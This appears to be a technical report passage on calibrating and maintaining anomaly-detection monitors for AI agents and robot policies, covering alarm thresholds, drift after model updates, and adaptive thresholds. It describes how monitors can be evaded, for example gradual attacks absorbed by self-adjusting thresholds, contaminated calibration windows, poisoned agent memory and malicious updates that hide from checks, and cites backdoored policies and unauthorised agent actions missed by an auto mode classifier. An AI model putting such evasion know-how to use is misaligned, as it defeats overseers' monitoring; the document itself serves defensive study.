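Auto mode involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur by chance in about 1 such run in 80,000. The real rate is probably higher, because an agent may retry something similar after a block. The chance of reaching 20 false blocks grows with run length. A session with 5,000 checked actions would average 20 false blocks, so it would reach the limit about half the time.

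Suspending the run stops an attack most reliably, but it makes false alarms disruptive. A pause disrupts less than termination if someone can quickly resume the run. OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews a long-running agent's entire run and can pause the session and alert the user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. As with a persistence rule, an attack can do harm during the wait.

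### Two checks in sequence

Suppose a first check flags 95% of attacked runs and 5% of normal ones, a second check alone would flag 90% and 2%, and an alarm requires both. If their errors are independent, the detection rate is 85.5% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. But if the first check also flags every normal run that the second would flag, the false-alarm rate is 2%, twenty times as high. Shared misses raise the detection rate, to 90% if the second check misses every attack that the first one misses.

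The opposite holds when either check can raise the alarm. Independent checks would then miss only 0.5% of attacks, but checks that missed the same attacks would miss 5%. Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that two equally good detectors cost less than a third as much as one when an alarm from either is enough, but they assume the detectors are independent. By their formula, that saving disappears if both miss the same intrusions.

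The two stages of auto mode use the same language model and the same record of the run. The first gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons at length about anything the first flags.

| Auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and lost about 11% of the detections, so a second check can be useful even if it isn't independent of the first. The false-alarm figures come from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rates come from only 52. At that sample size, a miss rate of 17% has a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%.

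Both error rates can be much higher in other settings. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the misses were actions the classifier does not check, such as edits inside the project. It missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check.

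Anthropic's study of paid testers shows how often a person and an automated check miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected 143, including 137 that auto mode also blocked. The testers therefore caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Letting either one stop a command would have raised detection from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%, or to 90.5% if their errors had been independent. Requiring both to agree would have reduced detection to 13%, although people asked to confirm a specific warning would probably do better than people clicking through routine prompts.

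### A design from start to finish

In a hypothetical deployment, an office agent completes 2,000 runs a day of 100 steps each. An alarm pauses the run until a reviewer checks it, and the reviewers can handle ten alarms a day. The false-alarm rate can therefore be at most 0.5% per run.

The team has 5,000 normal runs. It uses 1,000 to fit the detector, 1,000 to compare persistence rules, 2,000 for calibration and 1,000 for a final test. Calibration needs at least 199 runs for a 0.5% false-alarm target. With 2,000, the threshold is the 1,991st-lowest run score, and 95% of such calibration sets give a false-alarm rate between 0.24% and 0.85%, or 5 to 17 false alarms a day on average. If 17 a day is too many, the team can use the 1,996th-lowest score instead, which keeps the rate at or below 0.5% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

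The right persistence rule depends on how quickly an attack does harm. When the team staged practice attacks, the agent needed more than eight steps to find confidential data and send it out, so an alarm within eight steps is in time. The table compares rules that all have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per run, assuming independent, normally distributed step scores.

| Exceedances in a row | Percentile of the threshold, per step | Caught within eight steps, attack adds 2 | Attack adds 3 |
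|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995 | 21% | 81% |
| 2 | 99.3 | 48% | 97% |
| 3 | 96.2 | 58% | 98% |
| 4 | 91.3 | 61% | 98% |
| 5 | 85.7 | 58% | 94% |

The team chooses three in a row. Four would catch slightly more of the weak attacks, but it could never catch one that lasts only three steps. Because real scores come in bursts, the team calibrates the rule on whole runs, as described earlier, instead of taking the percentile from this table.

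In the final test, 7 of the 1,000 normal runs raise an alarm (95% interval 0.3% to 1.4%), which is compatible with the target. The detector catches 58 of 100 new practice attacks in time (95% interval 48% to 68%). The second interval covers only chance variation among attacks of the kind the team staged, so it may not apply to a real attacker who does something else.

If 1 run in 10,000 is under attack, the agent faces one attack every five days. The reviewers would see about one real alarm and 86 false ones every nine days.

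A second check can catch more attacks without adding to the reviewers' work. The team lowers the first threshold until 10% of normal runs, or 200 a day, exceed it, and sends every run above it to an automated check. If this check forwards 5% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, the reviewers still get ten false alarms a day. In the model, the first stage now catches 88% of the weaker attacks in time, and 79% reach the reviewers, compared with 58% before.

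If the two stages tend to flag the same normal runs, the second check might let through 20% of the first stage's false alarms, and the reviewers would get 40 a day. The team can prevent this by calibrating both stages together. For each calibration run, the team applies the second check at every step and records the highest first-stage level at which the second check also flagged the run. A run that the second check never flagged gets the lowest possible score. The order-statistic rule then controls the combined false-alarm rate, however the stages depend on each other.

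The second check also takes time, and any steps the agent completes while waiting for the verdict count against the eight. The team therefore has to measure the delay in seconds as well as in steps. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* corrects an earlier "latency in milliseconds" that was a count of records.

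The share of alarms that are real is the least certain figure in the design, because nobody knows how common attacks will be. With both stages, about 14% of alarms are real if 1 run in 1,000 is under attack, 1.6% if 1 in 10,000 is, and 0.16% if 1 in 100,000 is. The team should report this whole range to the reviewers, who might otherwise take months of false alarms as a sign that the detector is broken.

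## How far do alarm rates move when normal behaviour changes?

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while new normal runs resemble the calibration runs. But developers update agents, operators give them new work, and cameras get knocked out of place. Such changes in normal behaviour, called drift, can move the anomaly scores without any attack.

| What changes | Abrupt form | Gradual form |
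|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy | A new model version replaces the old one | The agent keeps learning during deployment |
| Its tasks | Operators assign a kind of task missing from calibration | Long tasks become a larger share of the work |
| Opponents or users | An opponent switches strategy | New users bring different requests |
| Sensors or tools | A search tool returns results in a new format | A gripper wears down |

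An abrupt change in normal behaviour breaks exchangeability at the next run, which ends the order-statistic guarantee. A gradual change also breaks exchangeability from the start, but the false-alarm rate moves only as far as the scores have moved. A new task is unfamiliar from its first run, but if it makes up a tenth of all runs, the overall false-alarm rate rises by only a tenth of the difference between the new task's rate and the rate on the other tasks.

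Thresholds are especially hard to set for an agent that keeps learning, because its policy may differ from one run to the next. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful the exchangeability assumption remains when the learner being monitored also produces the scores. BehaviorGuard, which compares an agent with its own earlier action probabilities, also needs recalibration when the policy changes.

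### The effect of half a standard deviation

Suppose an agent's anomaly scores during normal behaviour follow a Gaussian distribution, and their mean then rises by half a standard deviation. A threshold set at the original 99th percentile was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and is now only 1.83 above it, so the false-alarm rate per step rises from 1% to 3.4%. If the standard deviation grows by a quarter instead and the mean stays the same, the rate rises to 3.1%.

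False alarms increase by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. If a team sets the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of runs, each with 1,000 independent steps, the half-standard-deviation rise raises that rate to 8%, and the wider spread raises it to 28%.

Persistence rules also magnify the error. If steps are independent, a 3.4-fold rise in the rate per step makes three given steps 39 times as likely to all exceed the threshold. The mean time to a false alarm under a three-in-a-row rule then drops from about a million steps to about 27,000. Dependence between steps reduces this effect. If scores hardly changed within a run, three exceedances would be about as likely as one, and the increase would be only about 3.4-fold.

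For a fairer comparison, each rule in the next table has its own threshold, set so that before the drift the mean time to false alarm is 1,000 steps.

| Rule | Mean steps to a false alarm after normal scores rise by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|
| One exceedance | 210 |
| Two in a row | 140 |
| Three in a row | 110 |
| Five in a row | 95 |
| CUSUM, slack 1 | about 80 |
| CUSUM, slack 0.5 | about 40 |

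The rules that best detect weak, lasting attacks are also the most sensitive to drift, because a small, lasting rise in normal scores looks just like a weak attack. In a cumulative-sum rule with a slack of 0.5, for example, a rise of 0.5 in the mean score cancels the slack, so the sum no longer tends to return to zero.

Downward drift in scores is harder to notice, because operators see only fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement. If normal and attacked scores both fall by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate per step drops from 1% to 0.24%, and the detection rate for an attack that adds 2 standard deviations to the score drops from 37% to 20%.

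### The same threshold before and after a model update

Few published tests measure the false-alarm rate of an unchanged threshold before and after a policy update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) comes closest, but it tests single prompts rather than an agent's runs. Shire and Kim trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a related public version and kept the classifier and threshold the same.

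Across 16 updates, two of them tested on a second dataset, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the largest rise, it went from 1.01% to 15.12%. Under the normal-score model, that corresponds to a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations. Two of the cases show why neither the number of alarms nor the AUC is enough to judge by:

| Update | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUC |
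|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base version to instruction-tuned version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% to about 0.06% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the second case, the classifier still ranked prompts almost as well as before the update, but the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 26% to 63% because the threshold no longer suited the scores.

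False-alarm rates changed more at stricter thresholds, as the model predicts. Instruction-tuning Gemma-2-9B multiplied the rate by 6.8 at a 1% target and by 3.0 at a 5% target. The rate changed by less than a quarter in six of the nine comparisons that mostly involved already instruction-tuned models. Shire and Kim caution that those nine comparisons also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not explain the smaller changes.

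An update can also damage the ranking itself, which no new threshold can repair. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested similar classifiers on two language models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

For language-model agents, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a milder change. When an agent on airline customer-service tasks began to choose its words with some randomness, a failure detector's AUC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and recalibration raised it to 0.814. The changed agent had only 41 successful runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't include false-alarm rates.

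### New tasks that look like attacks

The evidence from robots covers new tasks better than new policies. *TMT* (2026) tests backdoor detectors on vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Its own detector has two branches, and it raises an alarm if either branch's score exceeds that branch's threshold. The first branch learns what the policy's input representations look like in normal runs, given the previous step. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of the runs' maximum scores, plus a safety margin. The second branch learns how those representations normally change from one layer of the network to the next, and scores the prediction error at one chosen pair of layers.

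The main test fits each detector on normal runs of three household tasks and applies it to seven others. A separate test fits the detectors on all the tasks. The table shows results for GoBA, a backdoor that makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal when a certain object is in view.

| Detector and what it scores | False alarms per run, familiar tasks | New tasks | Detection, familiar tasks | New tasks |
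|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT, both branches | 0.6% | 8.6% | 95% | 83% |
| RND, error in predicting a fixed random network | 3.4% | 37% | 86% | 0.6% |
| LogpZO, fit to a model of normal observations | 12% | 41% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Deep SVDD, distance from the centre of normal data | 4.0% | 43% | 62% | 43% |
| STRIP, response to altered inputs | 3.0% | 0% | 80% | 4% |
| FIPER, novelty of the observations | 3.8% | 1.1% | 70% | 5% |

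RND and LogpZO treated many new tasks as attacks. On those tasks their AUCs were 0.19 and 0.14, so normal runs usually scored higher than attacked ones. Deep SVDD flagged exactly three sevenths of both the normal and the attacked runs. This would happen if it flagged every run of three of the seven tasks and none of the others, so it was probably distinguishing between tasks rather than detecting attacks.

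STRIP failed silently on new tasks. Its false alarms disappeared, but so did nearly all its detections, even though its AUC barely changed (0.949 on familiar tasks, 0.940 on new ones). The TMT branch that scores input representations failed in much the same way. It detected 95% of attacks on familiar tasks and 0.6% on new ones, while its false-alarm rate only rose from 0.4% to 1.1%. On new tasks, nearly all of TMT's detections and most of its false alarms came from its layer-to-layer branch.

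TMT did better against two other backdoors on new tasks. It caught every run attacked by BadVLA, with false alarms on 0.6% of normal runs, and 74% of runs attacked by DropVLA, with no false alarms. On a real robot arm, with two tasks for fitting and two for testing, neither TMT nor RND made any errors. The rates imply that this test had about 60 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%.

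These results probably make TMT look somewhat better than it is. The comparison was made after the fact, and TMT's developers adapted the rival detectors. The layers TMT monitors were also chosen after an attack on a familiar task had been found, so the test doesn't cover the case of an operator who has never seen an attack.

Changes in the surroundings can have smaller effects. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera and simulated wear. Across six sets of simulated tests, a fixed band like SAFE's gave false-alarm rates between 8.2% and 23.2%, against a 10% target. On recorded runs of real robots, changing the task or policy version cut another monitor's AUC from 0.62 to 0.54, close to chance. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for those runs because five calibration runs were too few to set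 a 10% threshold.

False-alarm rates can also miss their target without drift. *RESCUE* (2026) reports rates of about 7% on held-out robot runs at a nominal 5% setting.

### Noticing that calibration is lost

The most direct check is to run the agent at intervals on tasks and inputs that the team controls, and score those trusted runs. Comparing their average score with the calibration average detects changes more reliably than counting alarms. Suppose the target alarm rate is 1% per run, and the team investigates if four or more of 100 trusted runs raise an alarm. It will investigate needlessly about 2% of the time, but it will notice a rise of half a standard deviation in run scores only 44% of the time. It can't notice a fall, because 100 runs without an alarm are common even when the threshold is right. At the same rate of needless investigations, comparing averages would reveal a change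 of half a standard deviation in either direction more than 99% of the time.

Shire and Kim estimate the false-alarm rate before and after an update from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored harmless prompts, assuming the scores are normally distributed. For example, if the mean rises by 0.3 and the standard deviation goes from 1 to 1.1, the estimated rate goes from 1% to 3.3%. Their check raises an alert when the estimate has doubled or halved. In their first group of updates, it caught 92% of the harmful changes and passed 90% of the harmless ones. A rule based on AUC caught only 2% of the harmful changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, caught more than the estimate did but passed only 54% of the harmless changes.

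The team controls the inputs to trusted runs, so a change on those runs can't come from an attacker who perturbs live observations, though it could come from a malicious update or a compromised tool. A dormant backdoor would go undetected, since nothing in the trusted runs triggers it. Trusted runs also don't cover new tasks or users unless the team adds them.

Another check compares the exceedance rate in live runs with its target. It is easy to run, but live runs may include attacks. A rise from 1% to 3.4% could mean that every score has risen by half a standard deviation, or that about 2.4% of runs are attacks. The median score helps to separate these cases. The drift would move it to the 69th percentile of the calibration scores, while the attacks would leave it near the 51st. The median can't separate drift from an attack that affects every run, such as a tampered sensor. *Where Does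 Detection Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about industrial control systems, where a measured shift doesn't identify its physical cause. If the threshold adjusts itself, the exceedance rate can stay on target even during a slow fault, as *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows.

Conformal p-values can be used to test the whole score distribution for change. They are uniform between 0 and 1 while runs are exchangeable, and they cluster near 0 when scores rise, as in a simulation in *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026). A test martingale can accumulate this evidence from run to run, and *WATCH* (2025) describes how to build one for any conformal method.

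Small shifts take many runs to detect. With the e-value 1/(2√p) from the section on accumulating scores, a rise of half a standard deviation in scores multiplies the capital by about 1.07 per run on average, so the capital takes about 64 runs to grow from 1 to 100. If the p-values rank each run among all earlier ones, new runs are soon compared with drifted ones, which weakens the evidence further. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives examples of such long delays. The capital also shrinks when scores fall, so a team needs a second bet on p-values near 1 to detect a fall.

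A martingale alarm means only that the distribution has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats the response, such as retraining or recalibration, as a separate decision. The distribution can also change without triggering an alarm. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change after which the p-values remain uniform, so no test based on them can detect it.

Drift tests also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several drift tests daily for 30 days without drift. With fewer than 200 samples a day, the population stability index, a common measure of how far two histograms differ, raised an alarm nearly every day. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised false alarms but hardly reacted to strong drift at 200 samples. Jadhav and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy to decide when to reset a robot monitor. In the simulated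 tests they used to design their method, the drift test fired a median of 17 runs late, and after the real-robot switches it fired for only one of four robot models.

An attacker who controls the update can also aim for a change that these checks miss. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompts and leave everything else unchanged. For one of three categories, this cut detection by at least ten percentage points in three of five attempts, and neither the AUC rule nor the estimated false-alarm rate revealed the drop. A check on held-out harmful prompts from each category flagged those cases, although Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack results. For an agent, the equivalent is to repeat staged attacks after each update, because normal runs alone can't show that the detection rate has fallen.

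## How can a threshold follow drift without learning to accept an attack?

When normal scores drift, the team has to move the threshold, but an attack can shift the scores in the same way. Suppose every score rises by two standard deviations one morning and stays there. A new model version or someone tampering with a sensor could have caused this, and a rule that computes the threshold from scores alone will treat both cases alike. To tell them apart, the team needs other information, such as a record of when developers updated the agent, results from runs that the team controls, or a person's review of the logs.

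### Recalibrating at a known change

When a tool changes its output format or developers replace the model, the team can discard the old threshold, collect new normal runs and apply the order-statistic rule again. This gives the same false-alarm guarantee as the first calibration.

A 1% target again requires at least 99 runs. The office agent from the earlier example would complete that many in just over an hour, but a robot might need days. Until then, the agent must wait or work under an outdated threshold. The new runs also have to be normal, because a threshold calibrated during an attack will accept that attack. When drift is gradual, there is no particular date on which to recalibrate.

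### A sliding window of recent scores

A sliding window recalibrates the threshold after every run by replacing the oldest score with the newest and taking the same percentile of the updated window. With a window of 1,000 runs and a 1% target, the threshold is always the tenth-highest score. The usual guarantee holds while all the runs in the window are exchangeable with the next one. If normal scores suddenly increase by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate in the normal-score model rises from 1% to 3.4%. It falls to 1.6% once half the scores in the window come from after the change, and to 1% once all of them do.

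Attacked runs enter the window in the same way. Suppose the window contains m of them and they all score higher than normal runs. Once m reaches ten, the threshold is the tenth-highest attacked score, so by the rank argument the next attacked run exceeds it with probability 10/(m + 1). The chance of detecting that run is therefore 48% with 20 attacked runs in the window, 10% with 100, and 1% when they fill the window.

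Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this effect on a monitor that checks each week for groups of accounts jointly collecting a language model's answers to train a copy of it. Thresholds set once, on early weeks, raised alarms in 12% of later normal weeks instead of the intended 1%, so some adaptation was necessary. With thresholds taken from the preceding eight weeks, one detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, while the others ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. But when an extraction campaign grew gradually during the calibration weeks, detection fell from 95% to 12%.

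A longer history didn't solve the problem. In a final test on 17 later weeks, Khilar calibrated three detectors on all earlier weeks, and a gradual campaign cut their detection rates from 98% to 32%, 89% to zero and 80% to 2%. Khilar's explanation matches the calculation above. A 1% threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so contaminated periods determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history. The test monitored accounts rather than agents, and the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored, far more than a real provider would expect.

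### Weighted thresholds

Weighted conformal thresholds are designed for a change in the mix of inputs, such as an agent receiving more long tasks than before. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the weighting in 2019, and Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, study its use in anomaly detection. Each run gets a weight equal to how common its kind is now, divided by how common it was during calibration. If long tasks have gone from 50% to 80% of the work, a long run has weight 1.6 and a short run 0.4. For a new run with score s and weight w, the p-value is

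p = (total weight of calibration runs scoring at least s, plus w) / (total weight of all calibration runs, plus w),

and the run raises an alarm if p is at most α. When all weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

The false-alarm guarantee requires the weights to be known or very accurately estimated, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. For an agent, each kind of run must also still produce the same distribution of scores. A new model version usually breaks that condition because it changes behaviour on the same tasks. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* adds that every kind of run must have been possible during calibration.

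Hennhöfer and Preisach show that a heavily weighted run may be unable to raise an alarm. Suppose a kind of task made up 5 of 1,000 calibration runs and is now 20% of the work. Each such run has weight 40, and the total calibration weight is 1,000, so the p-value of a new one can't fall below 40/1,040, or 3.8%. At a 1% target, no score can trigger an alarm. By their formula, the effective sample size of the 1,000 calibration runs is now only about 116. They propose smoothing the weighted scores into a continuous curve, which removes the lower limit on the p-value but gives up the exact guarantee.

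An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Hennhöfer and Preisach estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes recent inputs from calibration inputs. If many recent observations carry an attacker's perturbation, the classifier may treat them as a newly common kind of input and give them large weights. Hennhöfer and Preisach limit this effect by clipping extreme weights. For an agent, it is safer to compute the weights from something the attacker can't change, such as the task the operator assigned.

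Another version fixes the weights in advance, typically giving older runs less weight. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) credits Barber and colleagues (2023) with the theory of how much coverage a conformal method loses without exchangeability. Under their bound, the false-alarm rate exceeds its target by at most a weighted average of how much swapping the new run with each older one would change the joint distribution. The bound requires no model of the drift. But if the weights shrink by more than 1% per run, the new run has over 1% of the total weight, and no alarm is possible at a 1% target. Recent runs also get the most weight even if they were attacked, as in a sliding window.

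### Separate thresholds for each task or mode

If only the mix of tasks changes, a separate fixed threshold for each task can handle the drift. An attack can't shift these thresholds because they aren't updated after calibration. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) gives an example with time windows of different lengths. With a single threshold, the false-alarm rate missed its target by an amount that depended on window length. Using a separate threshold for each length restored the target rate for all of them.

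Separate thresholds can also improve detection. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) describes an anomaly, in a quiet part of a periodic signal, that a global threshold of 2.5 would have missed.

However, every task needs its own calibration runs, and drift within a task still changes the false-alarm rate. The team also has to know which threshold applies. If it infers the mode from the score, as the mode-aware CUSUM does, an attack may cause a run to be assigned to a mode with a more lenient threshold.

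### Tracking a percentile step by step

Online quantile tracking needs no stored scores. After each step, it updates the threshold q by

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α),

where e_t is 1 if the step was an exceedance and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and the gain η determines how fast the threshold moves. With a gain of 0.05 and a target of 1%, each exceedance raises the threshold by 0.0495, and every other step lowers it by 0.0005. These movements balance when one step in 100 is an exceedance.

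The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

(exceedance rate over T steps) − α = (q_{T+1} − q_1)/(ηT).

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. When it is above 1, no score exceeds it, so it falls, and when it is below 0, every score exceeds it, so it rises. The difference q_{T+1} − q_1 is therefore at most 1 + η in size. Over 10,000 steps with a gain η of 0.05, this keeps the exceedance rate within 0.21 percentage points of its target. The proof needs no assumption about where the scores come from, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every score.

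Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced, applies the same correction to the percentile instead of the threshold. It sets the threshold at the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores and updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t).

By the same argument, the error in the long-run rate is at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT). Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005 and a 10% target to predict stock-market volatility. With that step size and a 1% target, the bound after 10,000 steps is two percentage points, so the rate could still be as high as 3%. The bound becomes useful only over much longer periods.

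With a larger step size, the threshold adapts faster but fluctuates more. Gibbs and Candès found that the theoretically best step size depends on how fast the distribution changes. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes the need to know this rate in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that reacts faster while keeping the long-run guarantee.

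### An attack that the tracker accepts after 41 steps

Suppose that the gain is 0.05, the target is 1%, and an attack lifts every score to 2 units above where the threshold stood when the attack began. At first, every attacked score exceeds the threshold and raises it by 0.0495. After 41 steps the threshold has risen by 2.03, and the alarms stop. It then falls slowly until an attacked score exceeds it again, which causes one alarm and pushes it back up. From then on the detector raises one alarm every 100 steps, which is the target rate, even though every step is under attack.

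When the attack ends, the threshold is about 2 units too high and falls by only 0.0005 per step. It needs roughly 4,000 steps to return, and during that time a second attack of the same size would raise few alarms. Changing the gain only changes how long each phase lasts:

| Gain | Steps until the alarms stop | Steps to return after the attack, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | about 400 |
| 0.05 | 41 | about 4,000 |
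| 0.005 | 405 | about 40,000 |

The second column also applies to a harmless change of the same size, so a lower gain means more false alarms after every real update.

An operator who responds to alarms would catch this attack at its first step. The attack is more dangerous when nobody reads the alarms, or when each alarm only triggers an automatic correction.

Adaptive conformal inference can stop raising alarms even sooner. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, each exceedance lowers α_t by 0.00495. Three exceedances in a row take α_t from 0.01 to below zero, where the method sets the threshold to infinity. For about the next 100 steps, no score can raise an alarm. At the 10% target that Gibbs and Candès used, this would take 23 exceedances in a row. A team could prevent this by keeping α_t above some minimum, but the proof of the long-run guarantee would no longer apply.

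### What a guaranteed alarm rate leaves open

Gibbs and Candès designed their method for forecasts, where the true value arrives later and shows whether the forecast interval missed it, so every counted error is a real one. With an agent, an exceedance on an attacked step is a detection, but the tracker counts it as it would a false alarm. Its guarantee therefore covers the total alarm rate, not the false-alarm rate. If 5% of steps are under attack over the long run and the target is 1%, at most one in five attacked steps can exceed the threshold, even if no normal step does. A program that raised an alarm on every hundredth step, regardless of the scores, would have the same guarantee.

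*The Price of Self-Calibration* calculates how much evidence a tracker gives of a lasting rise in the scores. A rise of size δ produces δ/η extra alarms, give or take one, and then the alarm rate returns to its target. In the 41-step example, that is 40 extra alarms. In simulations with a gain of 0.05, six rises between 0.5 and 3 units each produced exactly the predicted number in all 50 repetitions.

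If the scores rise gradually, the same number of extra alarms is spread over a longer period. A rise of c per step increases the alarm rate by c/η, regardless of how far the scores have moved. If the 2-unit attack builds up over 20,000 steps, the operator sees about 240 alarms instead of 200. In a simulation with a target alarm rate of 10%, a sudden rise of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual rise of eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

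Those extra alarms are easier to notice than they seem. *The Price of Self-Calibration* shows that a tracker's alarm count varies much less than a count of independent alarms would. For normally distributed scores, its formula gives a standard deviation of about 3 alarms over the 20,000 steps, compared with 14 for independent alarms, so 40 extra alarms would stand out. Plotting the threshold gives the team the same information, because the threshold moves by the number of extra alarms multiplied by the gain. But neither the count nor the plot shows whether an attack caused the movement.

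The same paper proves a limit that applies to every detector. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to v per step in either direction. If a fault raises the scores by 2v per step while harmless drift lowers them by v, the scores are the same as under harmless drift of +v. The monitor therefore can't detect this fault more often than it raises false alarms. This is a worst case, and a fault faster than v could still be detectable without the opposing drift.

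Fixed thresholds can miss slow changes too. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated robots, starting at step 300 of a 1,000-step run. Three kinds of detector, including one with a percentile threshold, compared the error in predicting the next state with its level before the drift. As the drift got faster, the detection rate rose sharply from about 0% to about 100%. At some drift speeds, one of the robots, a one-legged hopper, fell before any detector reacted. At one of these speeds, it fell after 25 steps on average.

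*The Price of Self-Calibration* cites Hong's results as an example of a monitor absorbing drift, but Hong's baselines stayed fixed. Hong's monitor more likely missed the slow drifts because they were still small when the run ended. A fixed threshold would probably have caught them in a longer run, whereas a threshold that tracked the drifts could have kept up with them indefinitely.

### CP-uniGuard

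Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, adapt a threshold for vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Each vehicle compares what it perceives alone with what it perceives after adding other vehicles' data. The resulting score is higher when the two agree, so low scores are suspicious here. The threshold then changes as follows:

1. The detector labels the shared data benign if the score is at or above the threshold, and contaminated otherwise.
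2. It stores the score in a window of recent benign scores or a window of recent contaminated ones, according to that label.
3. It averages a high quantile of the benign window and a low quantile of the contaminated window.
4. It moves the threshold part of the way towards this average.

This labelling step assumes that the detector's own decisions are correct. An attack that scores just high enough to pass enters the benign window and can gradually lower the threshold. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with perfect knowledge of recent history could in theory stay just within the accepted range, and they suggest randomisation or long-term monitoring as future remedies.

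Their reliability theorem is meant to guarantee that the detector accepts at least a share 1 − α of benign data, but the proof wrongly assumes that only a share α of benign scores lie below their high quantile, when a share 1 − α does. As a counterexample, suppose benign scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, contaminated scores are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.35, and both error targets are 5%. These scores meet the theorem's conditions, but the threshold settles at about 0.59 and the detector rejects 38% of benign data. Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.4 would make no errors. Using the low quantile of the benign scores and the high quantile of the contaminated ones would correct this.

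In simulation, the complete system, CP-uniGuard, raised average precision in finding objects under one strong attack from 44.2 to 80.4, close to the 81.8 achieved when no vehicle was malicious. The tests of the adaptive threshold varied only its starting value and the window size. The threshold settled at about 0.4 from every starting value. Average precision stayed between 79.3 and 80.2 when the threshold started between 0.001 and 0.5, but fell to 76.7 when it started at 0.8. Hu and colleagues don't compare the adaptive threshold with a fixed one, report its false-alarm rate, or test a slow attack. Since it always settled near 0.4, a constant threshold of 0.4 might have worked equally well.

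Labelling errors can also reinforce each other. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines detectors that add items they select themselves to a reference collection. In all 96 settings measured, the share of wrong additions rose almost exactly linearly with the share of wrong items already in the collection.

A rule for the memory of language-model agents has a related weakness. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) recomputes its threshold each round as the mean score of the stored records minus a multiple of their standard deviation, and treats records that score below it as suspicious. Suppose the multiple is 2, all poisoned records share one low score, and all clean records share one high score. Once a fifth of the records are poisoned, the rule flags none of them, however low they score.

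### Safeguards on updating

This concern predates language-model agents. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes how Rubinstein and colleagues distorted a detector's model of normal behaviour by poisoning its data, and how Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai did the same to industrial-plant detectors that keep learning. The available safeguards all restrict which scores can move the threshold, or how far and how soon they can move it.

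The strongest restriction is to update the threshold only from trusted runs, so an attacker who can reach only live runs can't influence it. But the threshold then can't follow drift that the trusted runs don't cover.

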